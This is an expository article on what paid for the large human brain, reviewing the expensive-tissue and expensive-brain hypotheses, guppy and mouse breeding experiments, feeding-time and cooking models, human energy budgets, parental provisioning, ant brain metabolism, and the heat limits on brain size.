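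The guppy experiment is more direct. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred three lines of guppies for larger brains relative to body size and three for smaller ones. After two generations, brains were 9% larger in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained ones. The fish had not been selected for gut size, but Scientific American reports that guts were 20% smaller in large-brained males and 8% smaller in large-brained females. Large-brained females did better on a simple test of number learning, but large-brained males did not.

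The large-brained fish also had 19% fewer offspring, a figure that applies to the first clutch, according to HuffPost. The offspring were no larger, according to *Being Smart Comes at a Price*, a summary in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, so the parents were not simply producing fewer, bigger young.

A fish with a larger brain and a smaller gut might compensate by eating more or digesting its food better. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) tested both possibilities in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* and found no difference between the lines. The guts therefore shrank without a switch to a richer diet, which Aiello and Wheeler had considered necessary in primates. The drop in offspring may be one reason wild guppies have not already evolved larger brains.

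The guppy experiment is the best evidence that selection for a larger brain can shrink the gut, because the experimenters changed brain size themselves. The result may not apply to mammals, however. Fish are cold-blooded, and their whole-body metabolic rate is less than a tenth of a warm-blooded animal's, although their brain tissue uses about as much energy per gram. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and asked for similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

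### Mice with high and low metabolic rates

Researchers at the University of Białystok in Poland have bred one line of mice for a high basal metabolic rate and another for a low one, correcting for body mass, until the two lines differed by about 50%. Aiello had asked for a similar experiment that selected for brain size instead of metabolic rate. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compared these lines with mice bred for high peak oxygen use and with unselected mice.

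The high-rate mice had larger livers, hearts and kidneys. Their brains were no larger, but they learned faster. In one test, each mouse could open two drinking bottles by poking its nose into a hole, and one of the bottles held sugar water. The high-rate mice learned to choose the sugar water sooner than the others, and in a later test they learned sooner to avoid a bottle with a bitter taste. They were no more active overall and drank no more of the sugar water. In slices of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, synapses from the high-rate mice also strengthened more after repeated stimulation, which neuroscientists regard as one of the main mechanisms of learning.

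Goncerzewicz and colleagues conclude that there was no trade-off between brain and gut, and that the high-rate mice had larger guts. But the experiment is a weak test of the hypothesis. The brains didn't grow, so they needed no extra energy that a smaller gut could have freed up. The breeding also changed total energy use, and a trade-off is forced only if that total stays constant. All the mice ate the same food, so the experiment couldn't test the role of diet, and the gut is not on the researchers' list of organs weighed. With only one high-rate line and one low-rate line, chance genetic differences are also harder to rule out, although the researchers estimated their likely size.

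The paper's own account allows for a smaller gut later on. It suggests that early mammals first evolved a higher energy intake and more adaptable neurons, which made them better at finding good food. Some lineages, such as the apes that gave rise to humans, could then have reduced their guts and grown larger brains.

In a follow-up, *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025) found that the hippocampus was the same size in all the lines. But the high-rate mice had more densely packed neurons there than unselected mice, and more of an enzyme that cells use to get energy from oxygen. In one part of the hippocampus, they also had more dendritic spines, the small projections on which neurons receive signals, than the low-rate mice. Some of these results are only borderline significant. The high-rate mice did not have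 significantly denser neurons than the low-rate ones, so neuron density alone can't explain why the high-rate mice learned faster.

If the enzyme is a good guide to energy use, the high-rate mice supported their better learning by using more energy per gram of brain rather than by growing a larger brain. Every test that relies on weighing organs would miss such a difference, because two brains of the same mass may use different amounts of energy.

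### Did human ancestors need to save energy?

The expensive-tissue hypothesis depends on humans having an ordinary basal metabolic rate. Aiello and Wheeler compared the human rate with that of an average mammal, but they compared human organs with those of an average primate. A rate that is ordinary for a mammal could still be high for an ape, and measurements by Pontzer and colleagues suggest that the human rate is. After adjusting for body size and physical activity, they found that humans use about 400 more kilocalories a day than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference comes from a higher basal metabolic rate.

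The extra brain tissue in Aiello and Wheeler's table uses much less than that:

9.5 W × 86,400 s ÷ 4,184 J/kcal = about 196 kcal per day

The gap between humans and chimpanzees is about twice this amount. Human ancestors could therefore have fueled the whole increase in brain size by taking in more energy, even if their guts had stayed the same size. They had other uses for the energy, though, since humans have more children than other apes.

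Biologists have since extended the idea beyond the gut. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* lists studies of possible trade-offs between the brain and the liver, muscle and testes, as well as the gut. The expensive-brain hypothesis is broader still. It holds that the energy for a larger brain can come from a higher energy intake or from using less energy on anything else, including growth and reproduction. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* cites a recent review that found extensive support for it. Some of the evidence concerns energy supply rather than the gut. In two groups of rodents, for instance, populations high in the mountains have smaller brains than those lower down. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* attributes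 this to the difficulty of supplying the brain with enough oxygen and fuel.

The original hypothesis is now doubtful in its strict form, which holds that a smaller gut offset all the extra energy used by a larger brain and left the basal metabolic rate unchanged. A weaker version is still plausible, because the human gut seems to be small for a primate of human size and the guppies show that selection for a larger brain can reduce the gut. A smaller gut could have saved human ancestors up to about 200 kilocalories a day, but no one can yet tell how much of that energy went to the brain and how much to having more children.

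## What else could have paid for the human brain?

The expensive-brain hypothesis, which Isler and van Schaik put forward in 2009, treats a smaller gut as one possible saving among many. An animal's energy use has to balance what it eats:

food energy = body upkeep + activity + growth and reproduction + brain

A species can therefore support a larger brain if it takes in more energy, uses less for something else, or evolves brain tissue that uses less energy per gram. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for the first two. It doesn't list the third separately, but newer work on ants suggests that it should be included. Isler and van Schaik co-wrote the review, so it partly assesses their own idea.

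The energy balance must hold, because the energy has to come from somewhere. The hypothesis also includes the less certain claim that energy supply helps determine which lineages evolve large brains, however useful intelligence would be to them. For example, lemurs that live in groups face social problems much like those of monkeys but have clearly smaller brains.

### More food, all year round

Species that eat fruit or animals have larger brains for their body size than species that eat grass or leaves. Heldstab and colleagues cite this pattern in primates, bats, rodents, insectivores, and rabbits and their relatives. The pattern alone is weak evidence that richer food supplied the energy for larger brains, because fruit and prey are also harder to find than grass, and a larger brain may make such a diet possible.

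Interruptions in the food supply provide more telling evidence. Intelligence can help animals through lean seasons, but the brain needs fuel even when there is nothing to eat. Species in seasonal habitats should have larger brains if the benefit matters more, and smaller ones if the need for fuel does. In amphibians and mammals, strongly seasonal habitats tend to go with smaller brains. In a comparison of 1,104 mammal species, hibernators had smaller brains for their size than their non-hibernating relatives. Orangutans on Borneo, where long periods of scarcity separate the years of heavy fruiting, have smaller brains than those on Sumatra. Extinct island goats and dwarf hippos, which could not leave when food ran out, also had reduced brains.

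Body fat only partly solves the problem. Ketone bodies made from fat can cover 60 to 70% of the brain's energy needs, according to Heldstab and colleagues, and a fat animal is slower and uses more energy to move. Human ancestors therefore needed a food supply larger and steadier than an ape's.

### How many hours would a human have to eat?

An ape can try to get more energy by eating for longer, but there are only so many hours in a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how large a brain a primate could support on raw food. Their model requires that

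hours of feeding × calories per hour = body cost + neurons × cost per neuron

For the neurons they used the fixed budget of 6 kilocalories a day per billion, and for the rest of the body a standard formula with an exponent of 0.75. To estimate calories per hour, they took 11 primate species, calculated each one's daily energy need from its weight, and divided by the hours it reportedly spends feeding. The results ran from about 9 kilocalories an hour in the owl monkey to 335 in the gorilla, and rose with body mass to the power of 0.526. For a primate weighing M kilograms with N billion neurons, the condition becomes

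hours × 25.35 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

A 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons would then need:

Body: 70 × 70^0.75 = about 1,690 kcal per day

Brain: 6 × 86 = about 520 kcal per day

Intake: 25.35 × 70^0.526 = about 237 kcal per hour

Feeding time: 2,210 ÷ 237 = about 9.3 hours per day

Wild chimpanzees feed for about 6.8 hours a day, orangutans for 7.2 and gorillas for 7.8. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argue that an ape can't sustain much more than eight hours of feeding a day. Gorillas sometimes reach ten, but they also have to rest, build nests and sit out heavy rain, and orangutans lose weight in lean seasons even while feeding for about eight hours. A 70-kilogram primate that feeds for eight hours a day could support about 33 billion neurons, roughly the number in a gorilla.

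A larger body makes a large brain harder to feed. When body mass doubles, the body's energy need rises 1.68-fold but intake per hour rises only 1.44-fold, so the animal has to feed for about 17% longer even with no extra neurons. A primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, at a body mass of 24 kilograms. A gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons, and another two hours and twelve minutes of feeding a day, for its brain to reach 2% of its body mass, as in humans.

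By the same equation, *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo habilis*, with an estimated 35 and 40 billion neurons, would have needed a little over seven hours of feeding a day. *Homo erectus*, with about 62 billion, would have needed more than eight hours, and Neanderthals and modern humans more than nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus* must have changed its diet, and they favour the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's proposal that it learned to cook. Cooked food is easier to chew and digest, so it yields more energy per hour. Cooking would also have freed several hours a day for activities in which a larger brain was useful.

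The model's intake figures are weak because nobody measured how many calories these primates get per hour. The figures come from the same feeding times that the model is supposed to explain, so it unsurprisingly gives realistic hours for baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans. For the gorilla it gives 8.8 hours, an hour more than observers report. That error is serious because the argument about human ancestors depends on a difference of about an hour.

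Another difficulty is that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take longer to eat for the same number of calories, as National Geographic pointed out in an article on the study. An ancestor that switched to meat and fat might have escaped the limit without fire.

### Would a smaller gorilla have room for a larger brain?

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, rebuilt the model and reached the opposite conclusion. Their equation is

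H × Q = 103 × ((1 − r) × M)^0.75 + N × 6 × 10^−9

where H is hours of foraging, Q is kilocalories obtained per hour, M is body mass in kilograms, r is the brain's share of body mass and N is the number of neurons. They raised the constant for the body from 70 to 103 to allow for moderate physical activity. The cost per neuron is unchanged.

They give the example of a 110-kilogram gorilla with 33 billion neurons, which needs 3,695 kilocalories a day. They argue that if it shrank to 100 kilograms and ate the same amount, it could support 60 billion neurons, about as many as *Homo erectus* had. If losing about a tenth of its weight would let it support so many more neurons, the trade-off between body size and neuron count would hardly have held back evolution.

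The two models give such different results because they treat Q differently. Cornélio and colleagues assume that calories per hour do not depend on body mass, so the smaller gorilla still gathers as much food as before. In the 2012 model, a smaller primate also eats more slowly, which cancels most of the energy it saves by being smaller. The table applies both equations to the same gorilla with its feeding hours held constant.

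| Effect of shrinking from 110 to 100 kg | Cornélio and colleagues | Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on the body (kcal per day) | 241 | 164 |
| Lost from food intake (kcal per day) | 0 | 126 |
| Left for the brain (kcal per day) | 241 | 38 |
| Extra neurons | 40 billion | 6 billion |

Cornélio and colleagues' equation gives an even larger gain than the 27 billion extra neurons in their example. But raising the constant from 70 to 103 matters much less than it seems to, because using the higher value throughout the 2012 model raises the estimated intake per hour along with the estimated need. A human's feeding time falls only from 9.3 hours to about 8.6.

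The 2012 assumption is more believable for gorillas. An animal that lives on leaves and stems can eat only as fast as its mouth and gut allow, and these are smaller in smaller animals. Human ancestors who could cut meat from a carcass with a sharp stone were not limited in the same way. Cornélio and colleagues cite figures for hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari and Tanzania, who forage for three to five hours a day and bring in 2,140 to 3,000 kilocalories, or between 430 and 1,000 an hour. According to the paper's equation, a modern human who gathered 500 kilocalories an hour would need to forage for about six hours a day.

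But these people cook, so their returns don't show what a raw diet would have yielded. Their figures also count time spent getting food but not chewing it, whereas the ape figures include chewing. The comparison does show that the limit in the 2012 model applies to primates that forage as other primates do. Any large improvement in calories per hour would have raised that limit, and cooking is only one possible source of such an improvement.

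### Did fire come early enough?

If cooking provided the energy needed for a larger brain, people should have controlled fire by the time brains began to grow. Cornélio and colleagues sorted archaeological sites by how clearly they link fire to people. Burnt bones and ash at two South African caves, Swartkrans and Wonderwerk, are between 1 and 1.2 million years old, but their link to human activity is uncertain. The oldest strong evidence comes from hearths at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, about 790,000 years old. Evidence becomes common only in the last 400,000 years.

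The brain was already growing long before that. Skulls of *Homo erectus* from 1.6 to 1.8 million years ago, including early African ones that some researchers call *Homo ergaster*, had volumes of about 850 to 900 cubic centimetres. Cornélio and colleagues also found that brain volume in the human lineage rose at a steady rate over about four million years, with no jump when fire appeared. That result is less secure, because they plotted the largest known brain of a species against the earliest possible date for it, which can make large brains look older than they are.

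Early humans may have cooked even where no hearth has been found, since a small fire in the open leaves little that would last a million years. Still, the early increase in brain size may not have required cooking. By the 2012 equation, a 60-kilogram *Homo erectus* with an 850-cubic-centimetre brain, or about 50 billion neurons, would have needed to feed for 8.3 hours a day on raw food. That is only slightly longer than great apes manage, so some meat and a stone tool to cut it might have been enough. The gap widened later, as the requirement rose to 9.3 hours for modern humans, and that period overlaps much better with the record of fire.

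Cornélio and colleagues also tested whether cooking makes meat more nourishing. They gave adult mice either raw beef or beef roasted for 15 minutes at 220 °C and weighed them every day for four days. The two groups' weights changed by similar amounts, although the mice on cooked meat ate more, possibly because roasting had removed some of the fat. They copied the method of an earlier experiment by Rachel Carmody, Wrangham and a colleague, which had found that mice gained more from cooked food. Four days of weighing is a crude test, particularly as both groups lost about two grams on the first day while they got used to the diet, so the question remains open for meat. Cornélio's team did not test tubers, for which the earlier experiment had also reported a benefit from cooking.

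Some anthropologists now put more weight on how people obtained food than on how they prepared it. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* (Aiello, 2025) discusses an analysis of modern foragers which found that cooperative hunting and gathering brings in more calories in less time than the way apes feed. It is riskier, because hunters often come home with nothing, so it works only if people share. In that analysis, the faster intake matters more than energy savings such as those from walking upright or having a smaller gut. Aiello, who helped devise the gut hypothesis, reports this without objecting.

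### Humans use more energy than other apes

Feeding-time models estimate an animal's energy needs from its weight, but physiologists can also measure how much energy it uses. A person or ape drinks water labelled with two harmless isotopes, deuterium and oxygen-18. Deuterium leaves the body only in water, whereas oxygen-18 leaves in both water and exhaled carbon dioxide. The difference between their rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide the body has produced, and therefore how much energy it has used, over a week or two of normal life.

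Herman Pontzer's team used this method to find that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees. In The Scientist's *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains*, Aiello called this the first demonstration that humans have a higher metabolic rate. The higher rate makes the feeding problem harder, because at the 2012 model's 237 kilocalories an hour, another 400 kilocalories would take 1.7 more hours of eating a day. A person could not eat an ape's diet and live as an ape does.

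Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans’ unique metabolism*, also challenge the gut hypothesis's premise that the human basal metabolic rate is ordinary for a mammal. They used data on several hundred mammal species to predict the energy use of an average mammal with a given body mass, amount of fat and climate, then divided measured energy use by the prediction, so a value of 1 is average. The Hadza in the table are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

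| | At rest | In activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Chimpanzees | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Hadza | 1.64 | 1.24 | 1.42 |

Monkeys and chimpanzees use an average amount of energy in total, but they use more of it at rest and less on moving around. The Hadza use more energy both at rest and on moving around. People in the United States are less active, at 0.87, but their total is still 1.20.

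Much of the difference between "ordinary" and 64% above average comes from the choice of comparison. The 64% figure corrects for body fat and habitat temperature. Humans carry so much fat that comparing them by total weight makes their metabolism look slower, and mammals in cold places have higher resting rates than those in warm ones. Without these corrections, when a typical Hadza adult is compared by total weight with a mammal from a habitat averaging 10 °C instead of 28 °C, the resting rate is only about 18% above average. Aiello and Wheeler's premise was therefore reasonable for the comparison they made.

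The new figures don't remove the need for savings altogether. For a Hadza-sized body, the difference between 1.64 and 1.48 is

726 kcal × (1.64 − 1.48) = about 116 kcal per day

where 726 kilocalories is the predicted resting energy use of an average mammal. Yegian and colleagues estimate that the larger human brain adds 200 to 300 kilocalories a day to resting energy use. By these numbers, the higher resting rate covers about half of the brain's extra cost, and the rest would have to come from other resting tissues, perhaps including a smaller gut. Most of the additional energy that the Hadza use, about 570 kilocalories a day compared with a chimpanzee of the same size, goes on activity.

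This calculation is fragile. Yegian and colleagues estimated the Hadza's resting rate from a formula instead of measuring it, and the chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries. Across the human populations in the study, the resting value ranges from 1.57 to 1.78, which would put the difference from chimpanzees between 65 and 220 kilocalories. Pontzer's team attributed much more of the human increase to the basal rate, but their basal measurements for apes came mostly from young chimpanzees and one young orangutan. Researchers now agree that humans have a larger energy budget than other apes, but they don't yet know how much of the increase goes to the brain, or whether the increase came before the brain grew.

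### Growing up slowly

The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined PET measurements of glucose use with MRI measurements of brain volume from birth to adulthood. At its childhood peak, the brain's glucose use equaled 66% of the body's resting energy use and 43% of the child's daily energy needs. The brain's total glucose use peaks at the age of four or five.

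Older estimates are lower for that age. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites estimates that the brain accounts for 87% of resting energy use in a newborn and 44% in a five-year-old. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring glucose rather than oxygen. A young child's brain takes up about twice as much glucose per gram as an adult's, but a six-year-old's uses only about 25% more oxygen, according to figures in *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, a review of a group of inherited brain diseases. A child's brain evidently doesn't burn all the glucose it takes in. Scaling the 66% estimate down to match the oxygen figure gives about 41%, close to the older estimate. Either way, the brain's share is at least double an adult's.

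Kuzawa and colleagues found that children's bodies grow most slowly at the age when the brain uses the most glucose. As the brain's demand declines, growth speeds up again until puberty. They conclude that human children grow slowly to compensate for the brain's high energy use. Kuzawa adds, in Harvard University's *Inquiry & Impact*, that slow growth also gave children more time to learn.

Slower growth saves little energy by itself. A five-year-old gains about 2 kilograms a year, or 5 to 6 grams a day. At roughly 5 kilocalories per gram of new tissue, that growth takes less than 30 kilocalories a day, while the child's brain uses several hundred. The larger benefit is probably that a child who grows slowly stays small, and a small body needs less energy during the years when the brain needs the most. Growth is slow at the same ages that the brain's energy needs peak, but this doesn't prove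 that one causes the other, since hormones could set the timing of both.

Slow childhood growth may have helped to support the last part of the increase in brain size, but it explains the first part poorly. Fossil teeth show how fast an individual developed, and Aiello notes that australopithecines and early *Homo* seem to have grown up at about the same pace as living apes. The fully human pattern of growth appears only with *Homo sapiens*.

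### Fewer offspring, or more help

Across mammals and birds, species with larger brains take longer to develop and reproduce later and less often. Heldstab and colleagues interpret this as another way to save energy, because growth and reproduction are among the activities that use the most energy. This saving has a limit, because at some point females have too few young to replace the animals that die.

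Isler and van Schaik call this limit the "gray ceiling". They estimate that it lies at a brain volume of 600 to 700 cubic centimetres for an ape that raises its young without help. *Homo habilis* and the earliest *Homo erectus* had brains of about that size, and later humans had much larger ones. Yet humans seem to have avoided the slower reproduction that usually comes with a large brain. In the figures that Aiello uses, chimpanzee births are 2,013 days apart (about five and a half years) and human births 1,114 days apart (about three years).

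Aiello estimates that a *Homo erectus* mother who nursed each infant as long as a chimpanzee does would use about 3.9 million kilocalories between one birth and the next. On a human schedule, with early weaning, she would use about 2.4 million. But pregnancy and nursing would take about 300 kilocalories a day averaged over the whole interval, twice as much as for a small australopithecine on the chimpanzee schedule. She would also have weaned children who could not yet feed themselves. Other people, such as fathers, grandmothers and older children, had to supply the extra food. The schedules in the model come from living species, and a real *Homo erectus* probably fell somewhere between them.

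Among other mammals, species in which the father helps also tend to have larger brains, but help from other group members shows no such link. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that fathers are more dependable, because other helpers vary in number from year to year and may stop helping when food is short. This fits the evidence from seasonal habitats that a brain needs a steady supply of energy more than an occasional surplus. It fits less easily with accounts of human evolution that give grandmothers the main role.

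### Why the young can't pay for their own brains

A growing brain uses energy long before it can help the animal find food. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. A young animal is small, inexperienced and often pushed away from the best food by adults, yet its brain is large for its body and still forming connections. Without help, it would run short of energy for years. Van Schaik and colleagues propose that large brains could evolve only where parents supply the missing energy through large eggs, pregnancy, milk or food brought to the young.

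Birds provide a good test because some species feed their chicks and others don't. A duckling finds its own food soon after hatching, while a young crow depends on its parents until it has left the nest. Species that feed their young have larger adult brains for their body size, even though their chicks' brains are less developed at hatching. In a study of 1,176 bird species, those that provisioned their young for longer had larger brains. When the researchers controlled for provisioning, group size and most other measures of how mentally demanding a bird's life is were almost unrelated to brain size.

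The idea may also help explain the largest difference in brain size among vertebrates. Mammals and birds have brains roughly ten times as large as those of fish, amphibians and reptiles of the same body size. They also keep their bodies warm and invest the most in each offspring. Most fish release tiny eggs and leave, whereas mammals feed their young until they reach about a third of adult size. Because mammals and birds have both warm bodies and large, well-fed offspring, comparing them with other vertebrates can't show which matters more.

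Sharks and rays help to separate the effect of parental investment from that of warm-bloodedness. Most are cold-blooded, but their brains come closest in size to those of mammals and birds, and species whose mothers nourish the embryo beyond its yolk have larger brains than those that don't. This link suggests that parental investment has an effect of its own, but it disappears in species heavier than about 100 kilograms, so van Schaik and colleagues regard it as preliminary. No cold-blooded group has reached the brain sizes of primates.

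Parents that feed their young supply the energy for a growing brain when the young animal can't find enough food itself. The brain still needs the same total energy, so the adult has to find more food or have fewer young. For human ancestors, this makes it more important that adults could gather more food than they ate.

### Cheaper brain tissue

All these comparisons use brain size as a proxy for the energy a brain uses. In *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) tested whether that proxy is reliable in 11 related ant species that live mainly on seeds. They removed workers' brains intact, kept them in a nutrient solution and measured how quickly the brains used oxygen. They separately measured the resting energy use of whole ants.

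Per gram, brains of the species with the smallest workers used ten times as much energy as those of the species with the largest. The brain took up to 38% of resting energy in the small species, a higher share than in adult humans, but only 6% in the largest. Two of the larger species show how misleading size can be:

*Pogonomyrmex occidentalis*: 1.76 µW ÷ 0.114 mg = 15.4 watts per kilogram

*Pogonomyrmex rugosus*: 1.64 µW ÷ 0.229 mg = 7.2 watts per kilogram

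The brain of *P. rugosus* is twice as heavy but uses slightly less energy. A human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 20 watts, or about 14 watts per kilogram, which is within the range of these two ants.

Species on more recent branches of the ants' family tree also used less energy per gram of brain, and Perl and colleagues read this as a trend towards more efficient brains. The evidence for that trend is weaker. Eleven species is a small sample for reconstructing a trend, and the branches with the lowest energy use include the species with the largest workers. Small ants have to forage, navigate and defend the nest with very little brain tissue, so their neurons may be more active. The researchers also didn't count neurons or compare how well the ants perform, so lower energy use per gram could mean a more efficient brain or just a less active one. An isolated brain, cut off from the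 senses, might also behave differently from one in a living ant.

Pigeons, whose neurons use little energy, show more directly that such savings are possible. Human neurons seem to use about as much energy as those of other mammals, but the measurements can't rule out that they use a third less. If they do, a 20-watt human brain would use 30 watts without that reduction. The difference is about 200 kilocalories a day, equal to the most that a smaller gut could have saved.

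## Do heat, signal delay and childbirth also limit brain size?

Even if an animal could find enough food for a larger brain, the brain would produce more heat, its signals would have farther to travel, and newborns might have larger heads. None of these problems seems to set a maximum brain size near that of humans, although longer distances and bulkier wiring probably make each extra gram of brain less useful.

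### How blood cools the brain

The human brain uses about 20 watts, nearly all of which turns into heat. The skull and the brain's rounded shape slow the loss of heat through the surface. The brain therefore controls its temperature mainly through blood flow, according to *Lactate shuttling as an allostatic means of thermoregulation in the brain*.

Blood enters the brain at about the temperature of the body's core and leaves slightly warmer. The review *Heat, Hydration and the Human Brain, Heart and Skeletal Muscles* puts the flow at 750 millilitres a minute. A millilitre of blood weighs 1.06 grams, and warming one gram by 1 °C takes 3.8 joules:

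750 ml/min × 1.06 g/ml ÷ 60 s/min = about 13.3 g per second

13.3 g/s × 3.8 J/g per °C = about 50 W per °C

20 W ÷ 50 W per °C = 0.4 °C

*Cold exposure and human metabolism* reports that the brain is about 0.2 °C warmer than the blood arriving from the body. The calculation gives a higher figure partly because it uses 20 watts, which is slightly too high. *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* gives a heat output of 0.66 joules per gram per minute, or about 15 watts for the whole brain, which would warm the blood by 0.3 °C. Some heat also escapes through the skull.

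A few tenths of a degree is a small part of the safety margin. Temperatures above about 40 °C can quickly damage brain cells, according to *Cold exposure and human metabolism*. But *Body water conservation through selective brain cooling by the carotid rete* notes that goats have survived an hour with a brain temperature of 42.5 °C without obvious harm.

Hot blood from the rest of the body is a greater danger to the brain than its own heat. Hard exercise in hot weather can raise core temperature above 40 °C. Blood flow to the brain may then fall by about 20% and heat removal by about 30%, so the brain stores heat (*Physiological Function during Exercise and Environmental Stress in Humans* reviews the measurements). But the evidence on blood flow conflicts. *Brain strain* (Vrdoljak, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which it fell by up to 18% and another in which it rose by 10%.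 By the calculation above, a 20% fall would eventually leave the brain 0.5 °C warmer than its blood instead of 0.4 °C. The blood itself may be 3 °C hotter than usual, which would threaten a small brain almost as much as a large one.

### Would a larger brain overheat?

Capillaries run all through the brain and can take heat from the middle as easily as from the edge. If a brain lost heat only through its surface, it would get hotter as it grew. A brain twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface. If energy use rises with volume to the power of 0.86, the larger brain produces about six times the heat, so each square centimetre of surface would have to shed 1.5 times as much.

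Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, built a model of this heat balance. It treats the brain as half a ball that gains heat from its sodium pumps, exchanges heat with the blood and loses heat through the scalp. Deep inside a large brain, the result is simple:

brain temperature − blood temperature = heat produced per cm³ ÷ (blood flow per cm³ × heat needed to warm the blood by 1 °C)

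Brain size doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger brain is no hotter as long as its blood flow keeps up with its heat production. In measurements from six mammals, blood flow per cubic centimetre scaled as brain volume to the power of −0.10, falling slightly more slowly than energy use. In the model, the deep brain is 0.1 to 0.25 °C warmer than the blood in every species except the mouse. A mouse's brain is so small that the air cools it right through, leaving its centre slightly cooler than its blood. In humans, the air affects only the outer few millimetres.

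For a brain ten times the volume of a human one, which would produce about 145 watts, the same trends give:

Blood flow: 0.75 litres × 10^0.90 = about 6 litres per minute

Warming of the blood: 145 W ÷ 400 W per °C = about 0.36 °C

The brain would be no hotter than ours, but it would need more than the roughly 5 litres of blood a minute that a resting human heart pumps to the whole body. Hofman (2014) argues in *Evolution of the human brain* that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to meet such a demand. Citing an earlier analysis, Hofman concludes that heat and energy supply alone are unlikely to limit the human brain until it is at least ten times its present size. That may be right about what a body could deliver, but it leaves out the difficulty of finding another 2,600 kilocalories a day.

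One weakness of the model is that it counts only the heat from sodium pumps in grey matter. For humans that is 5.4 watts, about a quarter of the brain's real output of 20 watts. In a room at 20 °C, the model predicts that the head loses 11.4 watts through the scalp, so the blood has to supply the other 6 watts. The blood would then cool the deep brain but warm the brain as a whole. If the brain produced the full 20 watts and lost the same amount through the scalp, the blood would instead have to carry away about 8.6 watts.

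Brain temperature also depends on the surroundings. Babies with greater blood flow had warmer brains in open cots at about 26 °C, but cooler brains in incubators at about 30 °C. *Body Size, Cerebral Blood Flow, Ambient Temperature, and Relative Brain Temperatures* suggests that blood warms the brain in cool air and cools it in warm air.

### How thin can nerve fibres be?

Thinner fibres would let an animal fit more wiring into the same space, but they have more membrane for their volume and so need more ion pumping. In Karbowski's model, halving fibre thickness doubles how much warmer the brain is than its blood. If the brain can tolerate a difference of at most 5 °C, the model gives a minimum thickness, which the table compares with real axons and with two other limits.

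| | Axon thickness (micrometres) |
|---|---|
| Average in the cortex | 0.3 |
| Thinnest known | 0.1 |
| Minimum set by electrical noise | 0.1 |
| Minimum set by the size of the molecular parts | 0.06 |
| Minimum set by heat, at the firing rate that produces the most heat | 0.026 |
| Minimum set by heat, in a nearly silent brain | 0.0002 |

The average axon is at least 12 times thicker than heat requires. Fibre length is also well within its limit. A mouse neuron has 1.5 to 4.5 centimetres of fibre in the grey matter, while the model allows at least 2.4 metres. Including the missing heat would narrow the margin for thickness. If all 20 watts depended on thickness in the same way, the highest heat limit would rise to about 0.1 micrometres, which matches the thinnest real axons but is only a third of the average.

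Electrical noise is a more immediate problem, and more food or better cooling would not help. The channels that let sodium into an axon sometimes open at random, and a very thin axon has so few of them that a single accidental opening can set off a spike. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin says in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that axons become too noisy at a thickness of 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, somewhat above the value in the table. The thinnest axons probably already produce about six accidental spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

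Heat doesn't set a maximum firing rate either. When a neuron fires quickly, sodium enters faster than the pumps can remove it. As sodium builds up inside, the pumps work against a smaller concentration difference and use less energy per ion. Heat production therefore peaks and then falls slightly as the firing rate rises, and even at the peak a human brain would be only about 0.5 to 0.6 °C warmer than its blood. Sodium buildup would disrupt firing before heat did. At about 50 spikes a second, sodium inside an average fibre can at times reach the level outside, leaving no difference to drive the next spike. Karbowski estimates that real neurons average only 1.7 spikes a second in humans and 6.2 in mice.

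### Did human ancestors need a radiator?

In 1990 the anthropologist Dean Falk proposed that heat limited brain growth until human ancestors evolved a better way to lose heat. Small vessels called emissary veins pass through holes in the skull and connect the scalp with the large veins around the brain. In hot conditions, blood cooled in the skin could flow inward through them. Falk found that the holes became more common in the human lineage as brains grew, but not in a related lineage whose brains stayed small. Hofman describes this cooling system, or "radiator", as a possible "prime releaser", the role Aiello gave to better food.

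Cool blood from the scalp could plausibly help cool the human brain. Humans lack the network of vessels that cats use to cool blood on its way to the brain, and the human face and nose are small compared with the brain. But *Brain Temperature*, a review of how the brain stays cool, confirms that cool blood from the scalp can enter the skull through emissary veins. Arteries also run up to 15 or 20 centimetres over the brain's surface before they enter the tissue, which gives the blood inside time to lose heat.

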